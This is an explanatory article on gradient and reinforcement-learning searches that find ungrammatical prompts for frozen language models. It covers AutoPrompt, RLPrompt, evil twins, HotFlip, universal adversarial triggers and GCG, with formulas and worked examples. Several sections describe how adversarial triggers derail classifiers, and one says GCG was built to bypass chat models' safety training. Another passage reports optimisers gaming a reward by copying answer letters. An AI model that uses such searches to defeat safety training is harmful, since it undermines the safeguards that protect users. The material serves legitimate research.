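# Ungrammatical prompts found by optimisation against frozen language models

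## Frozen models, prompts and ungrammatical strings

A prompt is text given to a language model to steer its output. People usually write prompts as ordinary sentences, but since about 2020 researchers have also used algorithms to find them. The algorithm tries out strings on a frozen model, meaning one that is left unchanged, and keeps those that make the model score best on some task. The resulting strings are often ones that no fluent reader can parse. Papers tend to call them gibberish, but "ungrammatical prompts" is more exact because many of them consist of real words in no grammatical order.

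In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) found the string "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". When it follows a film review, the language model RoBERTa-large correctly classifies 91.4% of test reviews as positive or negative, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. In *RLPROMPT*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) found "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", which gets the model GPT-2-xl to rewrite a negative sentence as a positive one. Together with a second string for the opposite direction, it raised a combined score for content, sentiment and fluency from 33.6 with no prompt to 58.9. The best of three hand-written prompts scored 62.3, but the three averaged 53.4.

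Both models date from 2019 and are small by present standards, with 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the trained numbers, also called weights). Later models respond to such strings too. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) produced them for 17 open models, including versions tuned for chat, and *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) did so for a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters. None of these models is a large commercial system.

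### Tokens, frozen models and blanks

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into pieces. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the example of "lossless", which the early model BERT splits into "loss" and "##less". The hash marks show that the piece continues a word. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,500 entries.

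An algorithm that builds a prompt picks from this list and can put any entry next to any other, which explains some of the garbled text. For the request "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website", Melamed and colleagues obtained a replacement that begins "onas books auored A gateway URL". But word fragments don't explain all of the garbling. When the same researchers trained a small model on children's stories with a vocabulary of whole words only, the search still replaced a sentence about Tom playing in the grass with a string that starts "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles".

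A frozen model, also called the target model, is one whose weights stay fixed during the search for a prompt. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights for each task and so produces a separate copy of the model each time. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) report in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* that, for the largest version of Google's T5 model, each task's copy requires 11 billion parameters. With a frozen model, one copy serves every task and only the prompt differs. Freezing also matters for the study of ungrammatical strings because the model cannot adapt to the prompt, so any effect a strange string has comes from associations the model already had.

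The experiments use two kinds of model. Masked models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, are trained to predict randomly hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Given "The soup was ___ and I sent it back", a masked model can use the complaint at the end to fill the blank. Left-to-right models, such as GPT-2 and nearly all current chat systems, predict each token from the ones before it, so they would have to fill the same blank from "The soup was" alone. This difference has little practical effect on prompting. Shin and colleagues worked with masked models and noted that their method also works on left-to-right models as long as the position to predict comes last.

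### How a prompt makes a classifier

A model that fills blanks has no built-in output for "positive" or "negative", so the prompt turns classification into filling a blank. Deng and colleagues use the template "[Input] [Prompt] [MASK]", where [MASK] marks the blank. With the input "food is delicious" and the hand-written prompt "It was", the model receives "food is delicious It was ___" and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank.

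The experimenter has picked one token to stand for each class beforehand, say "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. These are the label words (some papers say verbalizers). Suppose that the model gives "great" a probability of 0.20 and "terrible" 0.01. The larger one wins and the answer is "positive". Whatever probability went to "cheap" or "cold" plays no part. In symbols, with $x$ for the input, $z$ for the prompt and $w_c$ for the label word of class $c$, the prediction is

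$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\; P_{\mathrm{LM}}(w_c \mid z, x).$$

The prompt's only purpose is to make the correct label word more probable than the others at the blank for as many reviews as possible. A reader can see how "It was" does this, but the procedure doesn't require a prompt that readers can understand.

The choice of label words also affects accuracy. With RoBERTa-large and a hand-written prompt, Deng and colleagues measured 82.8% accuracy on film reviews using "terrible" and "great", but 76.8% using "negative" and "positive". In the first example, Shin and colleagues let their program choose several label words per class, including "marvelous" and "philanthrop" for positive, and added up their probabilities. Their hand-written baseline had one word per class. In their tests, going from one label word per class to three raised RoBERTa's validation accuracy by roughly ten points, more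 than the six-point gap between 91.4% and 85.2%. That gap therefore cannot be attributed entirely to the prompt "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

The later experiment is cleaner because it fixed "terrible" and "great" for both sides. The optimised prompts of Deng and colleagues averaged 92.8%, against 82.8% for the hand-written one. However, Deng and colleagues used 16 labelled examples per class to train the optimised prompts and another 16 per class to validate them, while they took the hand-written prompt unchanged from an earlier paper.

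### Discrete and soft prompts

Every prompt quoted so far is a discrete prompt, also called a hard prompt. It is a sequence of tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a person can write it down and paste it into another model. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of such vectors tuned directly, and they need not match any token. Lester and colleagues report that a five-position soft prompt for the largest T5 model has 20,480 numbers, or 4,096 per position.

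Soft prompts are easier to optimise because their numbers can change in the small steps that standard training methods depend on, while a token can only be swapped for another token. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) reports, from earlier work, that tuning a soft prompt and then rounding each vector to the nearest real token strongly degrades performance. A soft prompt is also tied to the model it was tuned on, because other models' vectors are laid out differently. Anyone who wants to read the prompt or try it on another model therefore has to search over discrete tokens.

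### Two measures: perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity puts a number on how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $q_1, \dots, q_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(q) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(q_i \mid q_1, \dots, q_{i-1})\Big).$$

A sentence has a perplexity of 4 if the model gives each of its tokens a probability of one quarter, which is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, but the sentiment-rewriting prompts of Deng and colleagues averaged about 254,000 under GPT-2, with a very wide spread. GPT-2's vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000 on any text. Judging by the average, GPT-2 predicts these prompts worse than such a model would.

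Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Its value depends on the order in which the distributions are compared. If a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often under one prompt, but "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% under a second, the divergence from the first to the second is $0.5\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.1)$, about 0.51. The divergence from the second to the first is about 0.37.

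Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used this to compare prompts by their effects and ignore their wording. They drew 100 responses from the model Vicuna-7B to a natural prompt $p^*$, then asked how much less probable those responses $d_i$ became under another prompt $p$:

$$\hat{d}_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\big].$$

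An evil twin is a garbled prompt that draws nearly the same outputs from a model as a given natural prompt. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", an optimisation search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", whose outputs had a divergence of 3.7 from those of the original prompt. GPT-4, which saw the responses and had to guess the prompt, proposed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4.

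To put "nearly" in numbers, a value of 3.7 in natural logarithms means that a typical response to the real prompt is about 40 times less probable under the twin. Under GPT-4's guess it is more than 200 million times less probable. The comparison favoured the search, which optimised this number directly, while GPT-4 did not. The twin also preserves more of the real prompt than it appears to. It keeps "aerate soil", part of "ways" and, through the Hungarian word "két", the number two, which GPT-4's fluent version lost.

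### The search problem

All of these experiments pose the same problem. Fix a prompt length $T$ and a vocabulary $V$, and write $V^T$ for the set of all strings of $T$ tokens. Let $y_{\mathrm{LM}}(z, x)$ be the frozen model's output for input $x$ with prompt $z$, and let $R$ be a score for that output. In the notation of Deng and colleagues, the task is

$$\max_{z \in V^T} R\big(y_{\mathrm{LM}}(z, x)\big),$$

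with the score averaged over a set of training inputs. For classification, $R$ can be the margin by which the correct label word beats its rivals. For rewriting, it adds a mark for preserved content to a mark for the new sentiment. For evil twins, it is the total log-probability of the sampled responses; raising that total lowers the KL divergence, because the term for the natural prompt is a constant.

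Trying every string is impractical because even five tokens from BERT's vocabulary make about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ combinations, which would take over 800,000 years to test at a billion per second. Shin and colleagues instead used the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would help. Deng and colleagues trained a prompt generator, a small network that writes prompts and is rewarded based on the frozen model's output.

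No version of $R$ above contains a term for whether a human being could understand $z$. Each of them looks at the output. Nando Tezoh and colleagues regard this omission as the origin of the whole phenomenon. They start from the task of finding a question $q$ that makes a given answer $a$ likely, which means minimising $-\log P(a \mid q)$. In their view this is an ill-posed problem, and the remedy is to add a prior, a term for how probable the question is as a piece of text:

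$$\min_{q \in V^n}\; -\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(q).$$

Their experiment used 371 question-and-answer pairs and prompts of ten tokens. A search without the second term, which rewards fluency, found strings that had almost no fluency but made the model more confident of the answer than the real questions did. This fits the diagnosis, but the same search with the term included, started from random tokens, also ended in strings far less fluent than real questions. The missing term explains why a search can move into ungrammatical text, but not why it stays there when fluency counts towards the score. The difficulty of moving through $V^T$ one token at a time must be part of the explanation.

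### Three questions about the strings

It is unclear why the search returns ungrammatical strings, since $V^T$ also contains readable prompts. Some readable prompts may be just as good but missed by the search, or the best-scoring strings may lie outside ordinary language. Starting from readable text does not seem to be enough to keep the result readable. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) describes a method that starts with readable worked examples and only deletes tokens from them, yet it also produces incoherent text, with results close to those of the best available methods.

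Some of the strings transfer, meaning that they work on a model other than the one used to find them. Melamed and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 evil twins found on Vicuna, and 62 of the responses received the top mark for answering the original prompt, with GPT-4 itself as the judge. Strings that exploit an accident of one model's training ought to fail on another. However, the searches had started from readable guesses, and the twins printed in the paper often keep recognisable content words, so some of the success may come from a capable model's ability to infer the request from those words.

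A generator trained on a frozen model's behaviour learns whatever raises the score, and the score rarely matches exactly what its designers want. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) gives a small example from a search for prompts that change a model's tendency to flatter the user. In the multiple-choice test, the flattering answer was often labelled "(A)". Some of the resulting prompts contained the other letter, as in "apol al al b", and the model copied it. Shin and colleagues had guarded against a similar problem in 2020. When they searched for prompts that elicit facts, they barred proper nouns and the training answers from the prompt so that the search could not raise its score by inserting common answers.

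## Search by gradient, one token at a time

Most of the garbled prompts quoted so far came from searches that use gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that goes into a calculation, showing how fast the result would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Developers train a model by computing slopes for its weights and adjusting the weights a little at a time. A prompt search computes slopes for the vectors of the prompt's tokens instead. Since tokens can only be swapped whole, the slopes are only a rough guide to which swap would help.

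### From single letters to shared strings

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used such hints to make a classifier fail at sorting news reports, which it read letter by letter, into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a sentence about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, moved the classifier's answer from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

Their method represents each character as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 at the character's place in the alphabet. Replacing "d" with "P" moves the 1 from the place for "d" to the place for "P", so the estimated change in the classifier's error is the slope at "P" minus the slope at "d". One forward pass runs the classifier on the text, and one backward pass works back through the calculation to get the slopes. These two passes are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap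 at every position. Measuring each change exactly would take one run of the classifier per swap, or nearly 14,000 runs for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

One swap is often not enough, so Ebrahimi and colleagues added a beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step instead of only the best one. With a beam of ten texts, and changing at most a tenth of the characters, the method made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of texts with at least 90% confidence.

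Fooling a classifier by swapping whole words was harder than fooling it with misspellings, because a swap can change the meaning. Readers can still understand a misspelled word, but changing "good" to "bad" makes a different review, and a classifier that then changes its answer is correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed swaps only between words with similar vectors and the same part of speech, and left common function words alone. Under those rules they could create only 41 examples that fooled a film-review classifier, or 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly.

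In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem by adding text in front of the reviews instead of changing them. They wanted one short string that would push a model towards a chosen answer on any input, so they averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs. They started with the word "the" repeated, then replaced the words from left to right.

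For a classifier of film reviews, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Wallace and colleagues had barred sentiment words from the search, which could otherwise have chosen words like "amazing". A single word lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%. The classifier was a small recurrent network trained for one task, a type that transformer models have since displaced.

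A trigger of this kind already has the form of a prompt, since it is a fixed string added to every input. Shin and colleagues, including Wallace, kept most of the method but reversed the aim, searching for a string that would help a general language model answer correctly.

### AutoPrompt step by step

Their algorithm, AutoPrompt, takes a frozen model, a set of labelled examples and a template that fixes where the review, the prompt and the blank go. It then works as follows.

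1. Fill every position of the prompt with the [MASK] token.
2. Run the model on a batch of training examples and compute the gradient of the correct label's log-probability with respect to the vector at one prompt position.
3. Multiply this gradient with the vector of every token in the vocabulary, and keep the $k$ tokens with the highest scores.
4. Put each of these $k$ candidates into the position in turn, run the model on a separate batch, and keep the one that makes the correct labels most probable.
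5. Repeat, and after each round measure the prompt on development data that the search has not used. At the end, return the best prompt seen at any point.

The multiplication in step 3 is a dot product. If $g$ is the gradient and $e_w$ the vector of candidate token $w$, then replacing the current token, with vector $e_{\text{old}}$, changes the log-probability of the correct label by approximately

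$$(e_w - e_{\text{old}})^{\top} g.$$

The term $e_{\text{old}}^{\top} g$ is the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates requires only $e_w^{\top} g$. Ranking the whole vocabulary takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass. Step 4 takes another $k$ forward passes.

An invented example shows how the search can choose an odd word. It uses two-dimensional vectors, whereas real models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Let the gradient be $(1.0, -0.5)$.

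| Candidate | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.40 − 0.05 | 0.35 |
| "Clone" | (0.9, −0.2) | 0.90 + 0.10 | 1.00 |
| "film" | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.20 − 0.30 | −0.10 |

With $k = 2$, the search drops "film" and tests the other two on the model. Suppose the real gain in log-probability is 0.2 for "good" and 0.3 for "Clone". Both are smaller than the estimates, which can happen because a slope is accurate only close to its starting point and swapping a token moves far from it. "Clone" still has the larger gain, so it stays in the prompt.

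If the real gains had been reversed, step 4 would have corrected the order and kept "good", but because of the label probabilities, not because "good" reads better. Only a small share of BERT's vocabulary would continue the text grammatically at any given position, so a search like this will usually choose a token that doesn't fit, unless a grammatical fit also happens to raise the score.

### What the search gained on film reviews

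Shin and colleagues tested AutoPrompt on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They compared it with one hand-written prompt, which put "this movie was" before the blank and used "terrible" and "fantastic" as label words. They wrote this prompt before running the search so that the results could not influence it. The table also includes scores for a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the frozen model's internal vectors, and fine-tuned scores from a public leaderboard.

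| Model | Hand-written prompt | AutoPrompt | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% | 83.4% | 93.5% |
| RoBERTa | 85.2% | 91.4% | 88.8% | 96.7% |

BERT gained 19 points, three times as much as RoBERTa. But BERT's hand-written prompt did poorly for a task with two classes, so some of the gain may reflect a badly chosen baseline. Shin and colleagues also put far more effort into the search than into the baseline. They wrote one prompt by hand, while the search tried every combination of candidates per step (10 or 100), label words per class (one, three or five) and prompt tokens (three to six), which took two days on eight GPUs.

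The label words complicate the comparison for BERT, as they did for RoBERTa. Using three label words per class instead of one added about five points, far less than the 19-point gap. But AutoPrompt also used labelled data to choose the words. It trained a small classifier on BERT's internal vectors at the blank, then picked the vocabulary entries that the classifier rated most typical of each class. One resulting set has "partnership", "extraordinary" and the fragment "##bla" for positive, and "worse", "persisted" and "unconstitutional" for negative. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the choice of label words rather than from the prompt.

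Neither AutoPrompt nor hand-written prompts did considerably better than chance in preliminary tests on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another. When one class dominated the training data, AutoPrompt's prompts often just made the model more likely to predict that class. Shin and colleagues describe AutoPrompt as "sometimes brittle" and attribute this to its greedy search, which commits to the best token at one position before moving on.

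### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Most later work in this line uses a relative of AutoPrompt called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson introduced in 2023 to bypass chat models' safety training. GCG uses the same gradient estimate as AutoPrompt, but it shortlists promising tokens for every position at once instead of settling one position before moving to the next. It then creates a batch of candidate prompts, each of which replaces one token in the current prompt with a random choice from that position's shortlist. It runs the model on every candidate and starts the next round from the best one.

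The search samples swaps at random because the shortlists contain far too many to test them all. In a typical setting in *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), each shortlist had 512 tokens, which gives 5,120 possible swaps for a ten-token prompt. The search tried 32 of them per round. Two runs from the same starting prompt can therefore produce quite different final prompts.

GCG can be used for more than attacks. It needs a starting string, a score and a model whose gradients it can compute, and the score can be anything that changes smoothly with the token vectors. Cardoso and colleagues used it to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, such as one that responds to descriptions of magnets. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) describes using it to find pairs of tokens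 whose internal representations had a set degree of similarity, for experiments on memory. The search started with two copies of the same token and replaced the second until the similarity fell within the target range.

The outputs are typically garbled whatever the purpose. Cardoso and colleagues describe mixtures of languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments.

### The evil-twins objective

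Melamed and colleagues gave GCG another harmless task, the search for evil twins. The exact KL divergence between a natural prompt $p^*$ and a candidate $p$ is an average over all responses that the model could give to $p^*$. Nobody can list them all, so the estimate given earlier averages over 100 sampled responses, $d_1, \dots, d_n$. Because its term for the natural prompt is a constant, the smallest estimate belongs to the candidate that makes these responses most probable:

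$$\arg\min_{p}\, \hat{d}_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid p) = \arg\max_{p} \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(d_i \mid p).$$

The last step holds because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the logarithm increases with its argument. The final expression is a maximum-likelihood problem, a standard kind of problem in statistics where we look for the cause that would have made the observations most probable. Here the observations are the 100 responses and the cause is the prompt.

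Suppose two responses have log-probabilities of −20 and −24 under the natural prompt. Candidate A gives them −23 and −27, and candidate B gives them −21 and −35. The estimated divergence is 3 for A and 6 for B. Ranking the candidates by total log-probability, −50 for A and −56 for B, gives the same order without using the natural prompt's log-probabilities. The search therefore needs only the responses. The researchers use the natural prompt again at the end to measure the remaining divergence.

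$P(d_i \mid p)$ is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the response's tokens when its input is the candidate followed by the response. Computing it does not require generating new text, but every candidate string has to be scored against the sampled responses. The method also requires access to the model's gradients, which the companies behind models such as GPT-4 do not provide.

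### Reconstructing 100 prompts

The question about aerating soil quoted earlier was one of 100 requests that Melamed and colleagues drew at random from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chat models. For each request, GPT-4 generated five short, readable prompts as a baseline.

Another request was "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI." GPT-4 suggested "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?", which had an estimated divergence of 14.0. The search found a string with a divergence of 4.3 that contained "problem которы vil causedə To use zou AI". The Cyrillic piece is most of the Russian word for "which".

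Melamed and colleagues started the search either from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) or from one of GPT-4's five suggestions (a warm start). The warm-started search came closer to the original prompt than GPT-4's guess in 92% of cases. The cold-started search did so in 54%, which, with 100 prompts, is too close to half to show a difference between it and GPT-4.

The size of the improvements is more informative than the 92%, because any working optimiser should improve on its own starting point. These five cases from the paper's appendix show how much the size varied (lower is closer to the original).

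| Natural prompt | GPT-4's guess | Cold start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| When were atomic weapons first used? | 28.3 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| How can cities become more eco-friendly? | 12.1 | 9.7 | 3.6 |
| Give 5 examples of common family values. | 9.0 | 12.3 | 2.2 |
| I started eating healthier. | 41.8 | 23.8 | 23.9 |
| Explain the meaning of "I see not the waves but the hand of God". | 1.2 | 36.8 | 1.2 |

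In the first row, the responses misled GPT-4 into proposing a request to explain the bombing of Hiroshima. The cold-started search began with no readable text, but gradients alone led it to parts of the question's meaning in three languages. Its result includes "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), the word "nuclear" and the stem of a Russian verb for "use".

The last row shows the reverse. GPT-4 could copy the quotation, presumably because the responses repeated it, and the warm-started search returned GPT-4's sentence unchanged. The search from arbitrary tokens would have had to assemble the quotation one swap at a time, and it ended far from the original prompt. Neither start produced anything close enough to call a twin in the fourth row.

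Melamed and colleagues report similar results for warm-started searches with coding requests on three other small models: Phi-2, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2B. Divergence was higher after cold-started searches on Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size. For 100 sentences from another dataset, the average ranged from 13.3 on the smallest model to 21.0 on the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

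The divergences are estimates from sampled responses, and a string can fit one sample better than it fits the model's behaviour in general. Melamed and colleagues found that tuned soft prompts came closer to the original prompt when they used more responses. The abstract's claim that the twins "provably elicit similar behavior" is therefore too strong.

The mathematical guarantee is also weak at these values. One reason they give for choosing KL divergence is Pinsker's inequality, which limits how differently two prompts can behave:

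$$\mathrm{TV}(p^*, p) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p)}.$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two prompts give to any set of responses, so it cannot exceed 1. At a divergence of 4.3, the right-hand side is about 1.47, so the inequality rules nothing out. It constrains TV only when the divergence is below 2, which is true for some of the twins but not for many others.

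In practice the similarity can still be close. The divergence is summed over all the tokens of a response, so if a response had 100 tokens, a total of 4.3 would mean that each token was on average about 4% less probable under the twin. The measured similarity is often high and sometimes poor, and it does not prove that the two prompts are equivalent.

### How well the search searches

With the evil twins, it is possible to check whether the search missed a better readable prompt. The natural prompt has a divergence of exactly zero from itself, and it beat the unconstrained search results, from both cold and warm starts, in every one of the 100 cases. A readable string with a better score therefore existed each time, and the search missed it. (A warm-started search can't always reach the original exactly, because GCG keeps the number of tokens fixed and GPT-4's guess may be longer or shorter.)

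Cardoso and colleagues studied why GCG gets stuck. They replayed earlier searches on 50 features of Gemma 2 2B, generated 64 new candidates at each step from the gradient shortlists, and recorded which ones raised the score. Tokens near the bottom of a shortlist raised the score almost as often as tokens near the top, but the top tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain because a few of them raised it by a large amount.

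They also generated 64 candidates per step by sampling from the model's next-token predictions. Many of these helped despite ranking poorly by gradient, and the worst-ranked of those were mostly punctuation and formatting. The gradient is so rough a filter that it misses many useful tokens, and most of the selection happens in the forward passes.

The starting point also mattered, as it had for the evil twins. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from model-written text and three times from random tokens, on 50 features chosen to be difficult. The model-written start led to a higher score in 62% of comparisons. But scores also varied between runs from the same start, typically by a fifth of the strongest activation known from real text. In their main comparison, on 486 features, a gradient-free search that built prompts from tokens to which the model assigned high probability beat GCG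 on 43.6% of the features. Their own method, ADAPT, combines the two approaches and beat GCG on 70.4%.

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) measured the shortfall on a problem with a known solution. They fed 10,000 random strings of one to ten tokens to a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Each search algorithm received the model's full list of next-token probabilities and had to find the string that had produced it. GCG recovered 11.8% of the strings exactly, while their own algorithm, SODA, recovered 79.5%. They had set GCG's number of rounds to give the two algorithms a similar maximum computing time.

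SODA keeps a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary at each position and adjusts all the weights together in small steps, rather than swapping tokens one at a time. It checks whether the string made of the heaviest token at each position fits. It also pulls the weights towards zero at every step and restarts periodically, which helps it leave dead ends. Without the pull towards zero, its success rate fell to 20.0%.

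When the hidden inputs were excerpts from children's stories instead of random tokens, SODA recovered 95.7% of them, again with no reward for fluency. So a search that doesn't reward grammar can still return grammatical text if that text is the exact solution and the search is strong enough to find it. However, the model was tiny and the inputs were at most ten tokens long, and recovery rates dropped steeply for larger vocabularies and longer strings.

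Success also depended on how much of the model's output the algorithm was given. When Skapars and colleagues supplied 25 tokens of output text without probabilities, SODA recovered only 3.6% of the random strings and GCG 1.7%. Many different inputs produce the same text, so a string that reproduces the output can have little in common with the original prompt.

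## Training a prompt generator by reinforcement learning

GCG and its relatives need the frozen model's gradients to edit an existing string. Deng and colleagues instead trained a generator that writes complete prompts from scratch. Their method, RLPrompt, uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. RLPrompt only runs the frozen model and scores its output, so it could in principle work on commercial models whose weights are private, although Deng and colleagues tested nothing larger than GPT-2-xl.

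### How the generator writes and learns

The generator is built around distilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters whose weights also stay fixed. It turns the text so far into a vector of 768 numbers, and a final layer converts that vector into a probability for each possible next token. Between these two stages, Deng and colleagues inserted a small network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units. Training changes only this network's 3.1 million parameters.

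To find a prompt for classifying film reviews, the generator starts from the single word "classification" and draws the first prompt token from the 256 it rates most probable. It then reads its own token and draws the next one, until it has written two or five tokens, a length that the experimenters set in advance. It writes 16 prompts per training step. RLPrompt puts each of them into the template with every training review, runs the frozen RoBERTa-large to fill the blanks, and averages the resulting rewards. With $\theta$ for the parameters of the small network and $\pi_\theta$ for the generator's token probabilities, the task is

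$$\max_{\theta}\; R\big(y_{\mathrm{LM}}(\hat z, x)\big), \qquad \hat z \sim \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t}).$$

Unlike the earlier searches over strings, this one adjusts the parameters $\theta$, which can change in small steps. Training still computes gradients through distilGPT-2, but not through the target model, which only supplies a score.

The update rule is soft Q-learning. It treats the generator's score for each possible next token as an estimate $Q$ of the reward that will follow if the generator picks that token, and it turns the estimates into probabilities:

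$$\pi(z_t \mid z_{<t}) = \frac{\exp Q(z_{<t}, z_t)}{\sum_{w} \exp Q(z_{<t}, w)}.$$

The generator is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a token as another whose estimate is lower by 1, so it favours tokens with higher estimates but still tries others. It receives the reward only after the last token, and the updates then adjust the estimates for earlier tokens to reflect that reward.

A five-token run takes 12,000 steps, so the generator tries at most 192,000 different prompts. This takes about four hours on one graphics card when RoBERTa-large is the target. After the run, the experimenters keep the prompts that do best on validation data and discard the small network.

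### Putting easy and hard inputs on one scale

Some inputs earn high rewards under almost any prompt. When the task is to make a negative review positive, changing one word is enough for "The food is disgusting", while a longer complaint may need a complete rewrite. A generator trained on raw rewards would learn partly from which sentence it happened to get. Deng and colleagues therefore compared each prompt only with other prompts for the same input. If $Z(x)$ is the set of prompts tried on input $x$ and $R_x(z)$ is the reward for prompt $z$, the generator learns from

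$$z\text{-score}(z, x) = \frac{R_x(z) - \mathrm{mean}_{z' \in Z(x)} R_x(z')}{\mathrm{stdev}_{z' \in Z(x)} R_x(z')}.$$

Suppose four prompts earn 86, 90, 90 and 94 on an easy sentence, and four others earn 30, 50, 50 and 70 on a hard one. In raw rewards, the worst prompt for the easy sentence earns more than the best prompt for the hard one. The means are 90 and 50 and the standard deviations about 2.8 and 14.1, so the z-scores for each sentence are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and the best prompt for each gets the same credit. A drawback is that 4 points on the easy sentence count as much as 20 on the hard one, even if the 4 points are mostly noise.

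Deng and colleagues tested the technique with distilGPT-2 as the target, training five times with z-scores and five times without. Training without z-scores collapsed easily until the researchers rescaled the rewards by hand, and even then the results were worse and less consistent.

### A prompt that always gives the same answer

For classification, the obvious reward is the probability of the correct label word, averaged over the training reviews. But some strings make one label word very probable regardless of the review. Wallace and colleagues' triggers worked largely this way. A generator can find such strings too, and Deng and colleagues warn that it may then get a high reward without learning to classify.

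In this invented example, prompt A gives "great" a probability of 0.60 and "terrible" 0.01 on every review. Prompt B gives the correct word 0.20 and the wrong one 0.01.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word's probability, positive review | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Correct word's probability, negative review | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.305 | 0.20 |
| Reviews classified correctly | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

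The obvious reward prefers prompt A, which ignores the review, to prompt B, which is always right. The reward that Deng and colleagues used instead starts from the gap between the correct label $c$ and its strongest rival:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_z(c) = P_z(c) - \max_{c' \neq c} P_z(c').$$

The gap is positive if the model's answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. They multiplied it by one of two weights, depending on which case applied:

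$$R(x, c) = \lambda_1^{\,1-\mathrm{Correct}}\; \lambda_2^{\,\mathrm{Correct}}\; \mathrm{Gap}_z(c).$$

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the exponents leave only $\lambda_2 = 200$ for right answers and $\lambda_1 = 180$ for wrong ones. Prompt B has a gap of 0.19 on both reviews, so its reward is 38 each time. Prompt A's reward is 118 on the positive review and −106.2 on the negative one, an average of 5.9. Prompt B now ranks above prompt A, as it should.

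Deng and colleagues describe this kind of reward as jumping suddenly for good behaviour. With these weights, however, the reward passes through zero without a jump and only becomes slightly steeper. In the example, the result depends almost entirely on the gap, because prompt A's gain on one review cancels its loss on the other. They cancel only because there are equally many reviews of each class. If three of every four reviews were positive, prompt A would average about 62 and beat prompt B again. The problem did not arise here because the training sets had 16 examples of every class, but it resembles AutoPrompt's tendency to predict the majority class when one class dominated the data.

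The researchers also trained generators on film reviews and news topics without the piecewise component of the reward, using a small version of RoBERTa as the target. Over five runs each, the piecewise reward led to strong prompts more consistently. It is unclear whether the reward without this component kept the gap and dropped only the two weights.

### Classification with 16 examples per class

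Deng and colleagues compared RLPrompt with other methods on RoBERTa-large. The trained methods received 16 examples per class for training and another 16 per class for validation. Six of the seven main datasets cover sentiment, and the seventh covers news topics. Another four datasets include harder problems with up to 14 classes. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage.

| Method | Seven main datasets | Four further datasets |
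|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 56.7 | 54.1 |
| Hand-written prompt | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| Soft prompt | 69.2 | 66.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.5 | 84.1 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 72.2 | 48.6 |
| Discrete prompt with 50 soft tokens | 74.7 | 64.6 |
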